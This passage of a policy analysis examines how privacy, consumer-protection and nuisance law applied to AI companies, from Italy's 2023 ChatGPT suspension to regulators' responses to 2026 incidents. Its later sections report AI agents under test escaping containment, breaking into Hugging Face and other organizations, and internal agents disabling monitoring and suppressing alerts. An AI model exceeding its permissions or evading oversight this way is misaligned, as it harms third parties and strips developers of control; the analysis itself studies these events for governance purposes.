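Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT, a leading AI model, only four months after its release. After a ChatGPT data breach on March 20, 2023, the Garante issued an emergency order on March 30 temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites the company's willingness to protect both users and the people whose data it had used for training. ChatGPT returned at the end of April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy more visible and give Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data in training.

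The Garante's emergency order against ChatGPT got results in about a month. It is a better model for frontier oversight than a deletion order, because a regulator can lift a suspension that proves wrong. However, the Garante could act only because ChatGPT processed personal data, and the changes it obtained were unrelated to dangerous capabilities.

The formal case took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

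A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the case belonged to another regulator (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company established in one member state deals mostly with that state's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority told OpenAI that it recognized the company's Irish subsidiary as its establishment.

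The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent its files on continuing breaches to Ireland. The court ruled that the whole case should have moved there, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that the problem of changing establishments "mainly" concerns continuing breaches, and reasoned that this wording did not exclude completed ones.

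*Establish, Then Escape?*, a 2026 commentary on the judgment, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around product launches. A company could release a model, then open an Irish office, and so take any unfinished case away from the authority that started it. The Irish authority could pursue the case, but it would have to take up another regulator's investigation years after the launch.

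The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Its ruling established which authority may act, but not what a developer must do before training a model on personal data. The court also released OpenAI's guarantee, so Italy got no money from the fine. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had already removed its decision from its website, which makes the decision less useful even as an example.

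The commentary calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on the launch of a generative AI product. That description is narrow, because in 2025 the Garante also fined the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million. The Rome judgment notes that national authorities can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, and the GDPR allows these to last up to three months. A court might therefore uphold another temporary ban on a chatbot, even though the fine was overturned.

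The EU AI Act avoids this particular dispute by putting the Commission in charge of general-purpose models.

### Clearview AI and unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. The Italian, Greek and French privacy authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

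None of the four countries is known to have collected any of the money it fined Clearview. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and EU law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. A criminal case could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

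The United Kingdom's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction because only foreign law enforcement bodies and their contractors used the service. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining questions. The regulator won a useful precedent on jurisdiction, but this took more than three years, and Clearview hasn't yet paid the fine.

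Clearview had more trouble with an American state law. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy act by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The Illinois law was narrower than the GDPR, but courts could enforce it against the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to ignore European fines because they sell to European customers. The Clearview problem would be more likely with a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights for free and has no assets in Europe for officials to seize. People in Europe could still download the model.

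### How long precedents last

The FTC has also reversed one of its AI orders. In 2024 it alleged that Rytr's writing tool, which could produce customer reviews, helped people deceive consumers. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering a service for writing reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC canceled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* says this was the agency's first step under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for the FTC to review all its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation." That review also covers the three deletion orders.

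FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint had not described a violation at all. It lists three situations in which regulators and courts have held a company responsible for supplying the means of deception:

- the company gives sellers deceptive marketing material;
- its product is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

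The Commission found that none applied to Rytr. It repeated Ferguson's earlier objection that the theory would also condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or smartphones. On this view, a frontier developer whose model helped a customer break into a hospital's network would probably escape liability unless it had reason to know what the customer was planning. The argument is much weaker for a developer whose own agents break into another company's systems during a test, because no customer decided to break in.

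Because Rytr agreed to both the original order and its cancellation, two commissioners could withdraw the precedent without persuading a judge. This seriously weakens Solove and Hartzog's comparison with case law, since a court that reverses its position usually has to explain why to the losing side and perhaps to a higher court.

Court rulings are more durable, but they can also be overturned. For decades, lower courts let the FTC win refunds for consumers under its power to seek injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously decided in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that this power did not include refunds. The agency kept its authority to stop misconduct but lost its main way of recovering money in such cases.

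Investigative powers have lasted better than the conclusions officials reached with them. On October 28, 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and workers' pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that the agency criticized its own 2024 study of the subject for examining only consultancies, from which it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions." The new leadership rejected the earlier study but used the same kind of power to demand reports on the same subject. Investigative powers and experienced staff therefore seem more likely than settlements to carry over to frontier AI oversight.

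### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

The FTC is now using these powers on frontier developers. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed an inquiry, opened that summer, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models.

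On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

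As of November 4, the FTC had announced no action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC has therefore shown that it can demand safety records from frontier developers under general consumer law, but not that poor safety practices violate that law.

The demand for both marketing and incident records suggests how a deception case might work. Investigators could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers knew. If the company advertised that its agents could not act outside their permissions while its logs recorded them repeatedly doing so, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. A company that had made no such claim would be harder to accuse of deception.

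The FTC could bring an unfairness case without a false statement, but it would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Some of the 2026 incidents would be hard to fit into that test. According to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), OpenAI says its models interacted with several government websites but obtained only public information. If so, it is hard to identify an injured consumer. The attack on Hugging Face did more damage, but its direct victim was a company.

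Cases about data security offer the best precedent. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from hundreds of thousands of guests. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the FTC could treat inadequate security as an unfair practice, although Congress had never written a security standard for hotels. The FTC could argue by analogy that an AI developer must take reasonable care to contain its agents.

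Another appeals court limited that power in 2018. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonable" security program. The court threw out the order because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order that only required a developer to contain its agents "reasonably" might fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to specify measures, such as cutting test machines off from the internet or limiting which passwords an agent can use. To write those measures well, it would need people who understand how agents escape.

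Ferguson has indicated which theory he might prefer. In September, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks should be liable for the harm, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Infobae reports that he also told Reuters the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. This is consistent with his position on Rytr, since he would hold developers responsible for their own tests but not for what other people do with a product.

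A court may rule sooner in one of the state cases against OpenAI, such as California's. Eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws in October, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Even if the states clearly win, the rulings might establish little about containing AI agents.

The inquiry meets part of the test for transfer, because officials are applying consumer protection powers to incidents at frontier laboratories. But the FTC had those powers long before its first AI case. The earlier AI cases would matter if the same investigators are working on this inquiry and learned from those cases which records to request. The agency has not disclosed who is working on it.

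### Broad powers and their limits

The cases above depended on a deceptive statement, an injured person or personal data. None of these is necessarily present when a developer is training a model that could help someone build a weapon. The developer may have made no promises about the model, no customer has used it, and the dangerous knowledge may come from lawfully obtained scientific papers. A privacy authority could still examine any personal data in the training set, but that review would not address the weapons risk.

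The FTC Act allows action before anyone is hurt, because a practice can be unfair if it is "likely" to cause substantial injury. In the Rytr order, however, the Commission rejected a complaint that had not shown that such injury was likely. Proving that a rare disaster is likely would be much harder than proving that a review generator produces fake reviews, even though the disaster would be far worse.

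Defenders of general laws can reply that detailed statutes also have gaps and go out of date faster. Congress banned unfair or deceptive practices in 1938, and the FTC has since applied that ban to data breaches, face recognition and children's apps without a new definition each time. The ban might also cover an AI agent that hacks into a company, which a rule written for hiring software would not.

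This is a good argument for keeping general powers, but their flexibility also makes their meaning depend on who runs the agency. The FTC reached opposite conclusions about Rytr within about a year, under the same statute and on the same facts. The agency can also choose its targets. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the focus on the company appears to confirm this. OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, so the evidence of unequal treatment is still weak.

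General consumer law works better when another law requires companies to make statements that officials can check. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and bans materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that published a framework and secretly ignored it could face action by the state's Attorney General under SB 53, and possibly by the FTC for deception. Without a duty to publish, deception law gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

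## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during testing. Few legislators had planned for such an event, so governments had to rely on existing laws and staff. Their responses are the most direct evidence so far of which institutions could act.

### The incidents

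On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 700 of them allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The direct damage seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets and no other customer content. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

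Anthropic disclosed later in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. In a separate case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. California's lawyers say this happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but the press did not report it until late September.

OpenAI also told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 of these incidents by mid-November. The larger figure may include cases in which an agent reached the internet without permission and did little else, so it is not a count of successful attacks.

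The problem continued after OpenAI tightened its security. California alleges that on September 20 another agent got out of its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run went on for two more hours before staff stopped it.

These incidents happened while developers were testing or training models. No employer, bank or hospital was using the agents for a regulated purpose, so laws that govern specific uses of AI mostly did not apply.

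### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier law in force that summer. It did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. The damage was also far below the level that the frontier laws define as catastrophic.

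The only other clause of the law that might have applied was the one on deception, which does not require any harm. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not have protected OpenAI, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not just that OpenAI failed to notice them. It would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

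A later disclosure, from early October, might fit the clause better. OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, OpenAI may have owed the state a report within 15 days.

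It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report about any of these events, because such reports are confidential and the state has not yet published its first annual summary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which the law regulates, also wants it to cover more. Engadget reports that OpenAI asked for stronger protection against models that get past a developer's own security, in addition to the monitoring it requested in August. Such a change would also help OpenAI by binding its competitors.

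Legislators wrote SB 53 for frontier models and chose its injury-based trigger, so rules about hiring or credit did not cause this failure.

On September 4, the lawmakers who wrote the three state frontier laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their view that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action." They did not want the pact to replace legislation, but they were asking for voluntary action seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, when two of the three laws had yet to take effect.

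### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September. His office subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Both claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rely on laws much older than modern AI.

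The **Unfair Competition Law** bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In a fairly ordinary deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.

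California's Civil Code of 1872 lets public officials sue to stop a public nuisance, meaning one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs its social value.

The nuisance claim matters more for catastrophic risk. Earlier cases against AI companies depended on a deceptive statement, an injured person or personal data. A nuisance claim may need none of these if the state can show a substantial and unreasonable danger to the public. It could therefore apply to a developer that had made no promises and had not yet released its model.

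Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors. But Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance verdict over opioids in 2021, partly because it did not want to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI is in one way more traditional than either, because it concerns something that escaped from the company's own operations, like smoke from a factory.

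California's case relies heavily on foreseeability. The state's lawyers say that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed protections for the tests and used an environment with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI has described the same attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a court could find that OpenAI should have prevented the attack even if nobody there ordered it.

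This approach also avoids a difficulty in computer crime law, which usually requires a person to have intended the unauthorized access. But it may lead other developers to warn the public less, because the complaint cites OpenAI's years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger.

### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition (restitution) and give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments.

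The civil penalties are $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But other ways of counting violations can produce much larger totals. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of individual deceptive communications.

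An injunction could change OpenAI's behavior more than either sum. SB 53 largely lets a developer choose its own precautions and then requires it to follow them, whereas a judge could order particular controls on testing. The order would have to be specific enough to enforce, and the Attorney General's office would need people who could tell whether a test environment was secure. Outside experts could help with this, at least during the case.

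OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The state disputes the last point, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

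These allegations are untested. No court has decided whether OpenAI misled anyone, created a nuisance or failed to comply with a subpoena.

The investigation has already revealed how many times OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Without it, the public would have known about only 27 incidents. But if the state's account is right, its subpoenas yielded a total without the details investigators would need to understand it. A frontier law with a lower reporting threshold could have required a description of each incident within days.

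A decision may also take years. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can impose temporary measures much sooner, but the state took four months to file its complaint. The Federal Aviation Administration took about as long to start a new reporting system after the crash of TWA Flight 514.

### Where California's capacity came from

Bonta's office had been applying general law to AI well before the attack. Clough (2025) reports in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'* that Bonta told businesses in January 2025 that various existing laws covered AI. Bonta used the phrase "Wild West" again in the title of his announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

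The office was also hiring and training for this work. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" that was adding in-house expertise. Its announced concerns were present harms, including chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or encourage suicide. The state was also investigating xAI over sexual images.

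Nicklas Akers and Stacey Schesser, the first two lawyers listed after Bonta on the complaint, had worked for years on the office's consumer protection and privacy cases. This meets the first condition for transfer more clearly than any other evidence from the 2026 incidents.

The second condition is harder to meet. California's consumer lawyers and the Unfair Competition Law existed long before the AI program, so Bonta could probably have sued without the program. It may have helped the office move faster or ask better questions, but the complaint does not identify which staff came from it.

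OpenAI's history gave Bonta another source of authority. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Bonta's office therefore already had promises to check. A developer that had always been an ordinary business would not have had to make those promises to the Attorney General.

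Other lawyers have used the same consumer law. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a wider range of incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to break into a university's digital library. One of the groups' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. He now applies his experience of public enforcement to private litigation, so it is no longer available to a government.

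The private suit names five companies, so OpenAI's complaint about being singled out does not apply to it. Unlike Bonta, the private plaintiffs must show under the Unfair Competition Law that they lost money or property because of the conduct.

Fifteen states have also jointly demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, attributes the attack to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released." OpenAI was running a test, and one of the models involved had not been released to the public. The press release may just be loosely worded, but whether a model has been released can determine whether a frontier AI law applies.

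### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission received private notice of the July attack before OpenAI published its account. It could not yet compel OpenAI to add anything to that account, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2. The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, 27 days after those powers began and 44 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

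Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores formal questions like these, or answers them misleadingly, can be fined for that alone. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Some press reports give other figures, perhaps because the Act sets different limits for other violations.

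California's experience suggests why this power is useful. If a company answers a subpoena inadequately, a US state attorney general usually has to ask a court to enforce it. The Commission can impose the fine itself, although the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

The larger dispute is whether the Act covers models still being tested. It excludes research done before a model is placed on the market, but Article 55 covers risks from development, and the two provisions are hard to reconcile.

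Another argument for covering such models is that the exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions," and agents that break into another company's systems are acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an escape from a closed test.

The July attack involved models including GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission has a stronger case for asking about GPT-5.6 if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market. But OpenAI says the agents ran primarily on an internal research model, so the Act may give the Commission weaker authority over the model that did most of the damage.

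The AI Office could still make progress without settling the question by asking OpenAI how it protects and monitors its released models, since much of the answer would probably apply to its testing as well. But a company determined to resist could refuse to discuss anything beyond its released models. Courts may then have to decide what "testing" means, which could take longer than developing several new models.

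The Act's high-risk rules did not help, because they don't apply until December 2027. They would not have covered a model trying to pass a hacking test anyway, because they govern uses such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers.

### Australia's inquiry

In Australia, access to the government portal led to a parliamentary inquiry. Parliament's power to investigate predates any AI law and applies whether or not a model has been released or anyone has been hurt. An inquiry can gather evidence in public and recommend legislation, but it cannot fine OpenAI for the access or order changes to its testing, and it has little power to compel executives who live in San Francisco.

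Australia had few other tools designed for frontier developers. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. Those laws can deal with many harms inside the country but are harder to use against a foreign company whose agent entered a government website from a test environment abroad.

The delay before the public learned of the incident is just as important. If California's date is right, the first press reports came about three months after the access in June. Better investigative powers would not have helped officials until they knew there was something to investigate.

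### California's September order and November recommendations

On September 18, Governor Newsom issued an order meant to speed up California's two new laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Recommendations on verification, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown followed on November 18.

Verification has the most to build on, since SB 813 already provides for qualified outside organizations, though developers don't have to hire one. Wider reporting would address the gap in SB 53 if it covered loss of control and unauthorized access even when no one is injured. Legislators could make that change in a few sentences, but they would also need to decide which incidents are minor enough to go unreported, because requiring a report of every blocked attempt could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services.

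An emergency shutdown power would be more of a departure, because none of the state's existing duties for frontier developers works like it. Officials would need to know who may give the order, what evidence is enough, which computers it covers and when the developer may restart them. Someone would also need to be available at night. In the September 20 incident, OpenAI's own staff took two hours to stop a training run after the company detected the problem, and a state official who had to be telephoned first would have taken longer.

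Such a power could do more to prevent a second attack than to interrupt the first. California could follow the example of Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT, a case of present-harm regulation, and respond to dangerous testing with a short suspension, a list of conditions and a quick review. It would still need technical staff to decide whether the conditions had been met.

The recommendations do not themselves impose duties on developers. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide how much becomes law. Their choice could affect policy elsewhere, because New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also argues that California's decisions on implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

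### What each kind of law achieved

The table sorts the responses by legal basis. It counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16.

| Response | Kind of law | First formal step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reporting | Frontier law | None known | The attack fell below the law's threshold |
| EU AI Office's requests | Frontier law | Day 44 | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic; dispute over models under test |
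| California's investigation and suit | Old general law | By day 52; suit on day 123 | OpenAI disclosed more than 80 losses of control; no ruling |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Old general law | Confirmed on day 76, after opening in the summer | Demands for documents and testimony; no case announced |
| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Old general power | Separate incident | Public examination of the access; no power to penalize |
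| Newsom's order and the November recommendations | Order under existing authority; proposed new powers | Day 64; recommendations on day 125 | Faster work on auditor laws; shutdown power only proposed |
| Rules on hiring, credit and automated decisions | Present-harm AI law | None known | No known role |

No government stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face discovered it, and OpenAI then moved to contain its agents. Every official response in the table began weeks later, so the episode mainly tested whether governments could investigate and correct a failure after it was over.

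The EU used its frontier AI law to demand answers soon after its powers under that law began, while California's frontier AI law did not apply. General law took longer to produce a formal step but covered more, because neither consumer protection nor nuisance law depends on an AI-specific definition of an incident. This flexibility also makes general law less predictable, since OpenAI could not have looked up in advance exactly which testing precautions California would consider adequate.

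AI laws written for present harms played no visible part in governments' responses. Regulating present harms looks somewhat more useful as preparation if it includes enforcing consumer law against AI companies. California's lawyers had gained experience in privacy and chatbot cases, and they used familiar powers against OpenAI. The useful preparation therefore came from an enforcement office and its staff, and there is no sign that it came from the special rules for hiring software or automated decisions. A government that wanted to repeat California's response would do better to hire experienced consumer lawyers than to copy New York City's hiring-software law, Local Law 144.

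Lock-in also explains little of the trouble. The SB 53 threshold came from a law on frontier AI, and the American consumer cases proceeded without anyone needing to amend a use-based statute first. The EU is a partial exception, because its dispute about testing comes from the product-safety concept of placing something on the market.

### What one episode cannot show

The attack was unusually easy to investigate. Hugging Face noticed it and spoke publicly. OpenAI published an account, had offices in California and wanted to keep doing business in Europe. A foreign developer with no local assets might have ignored the same subpoenas. If a criminal group had been running a stolen model, investigators would not have known where to send the subpoenas.

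The harm was also limited enough that hospitals stayed open and the power stayed on, so officials could spend weeks drafting questions. In a catastrophic attack, they would have to warn targets, restore services and perhaps shut down computers within hours. The 2026 responses provide very little evidence of whether any of these governments could do that.

The type of incident affected which laws were useful. An agent that escapes during a test has no customers, so rules on hiring or lending don't apply. If a widely used agent had emptied people's bank accounts, consumer and financial regulators would have had a much larger role, and rules on automated decisions might have mattered too. One hacking case therefore doesn't show that laws on present AI harms can never help with a larger danger.

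The episode also cannot show what would have happened without earlier regulation. California had consumer lawyers, an AI program, a frontier law and an agreement with OpenAI all at once, so it is unclear how much the response depended on any one of them. A comparison with a state that lacked the AI program would help, but most other states have so far acted together or left the hardest investigation to California.

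The cases are also unfinished. If a court accepts the nuisance claim, an 1872 law could become one of the strongest controls on AI testing in the United States. If the court dismisses it, the state may still have a deception case, but only over what OpenAI told the public.
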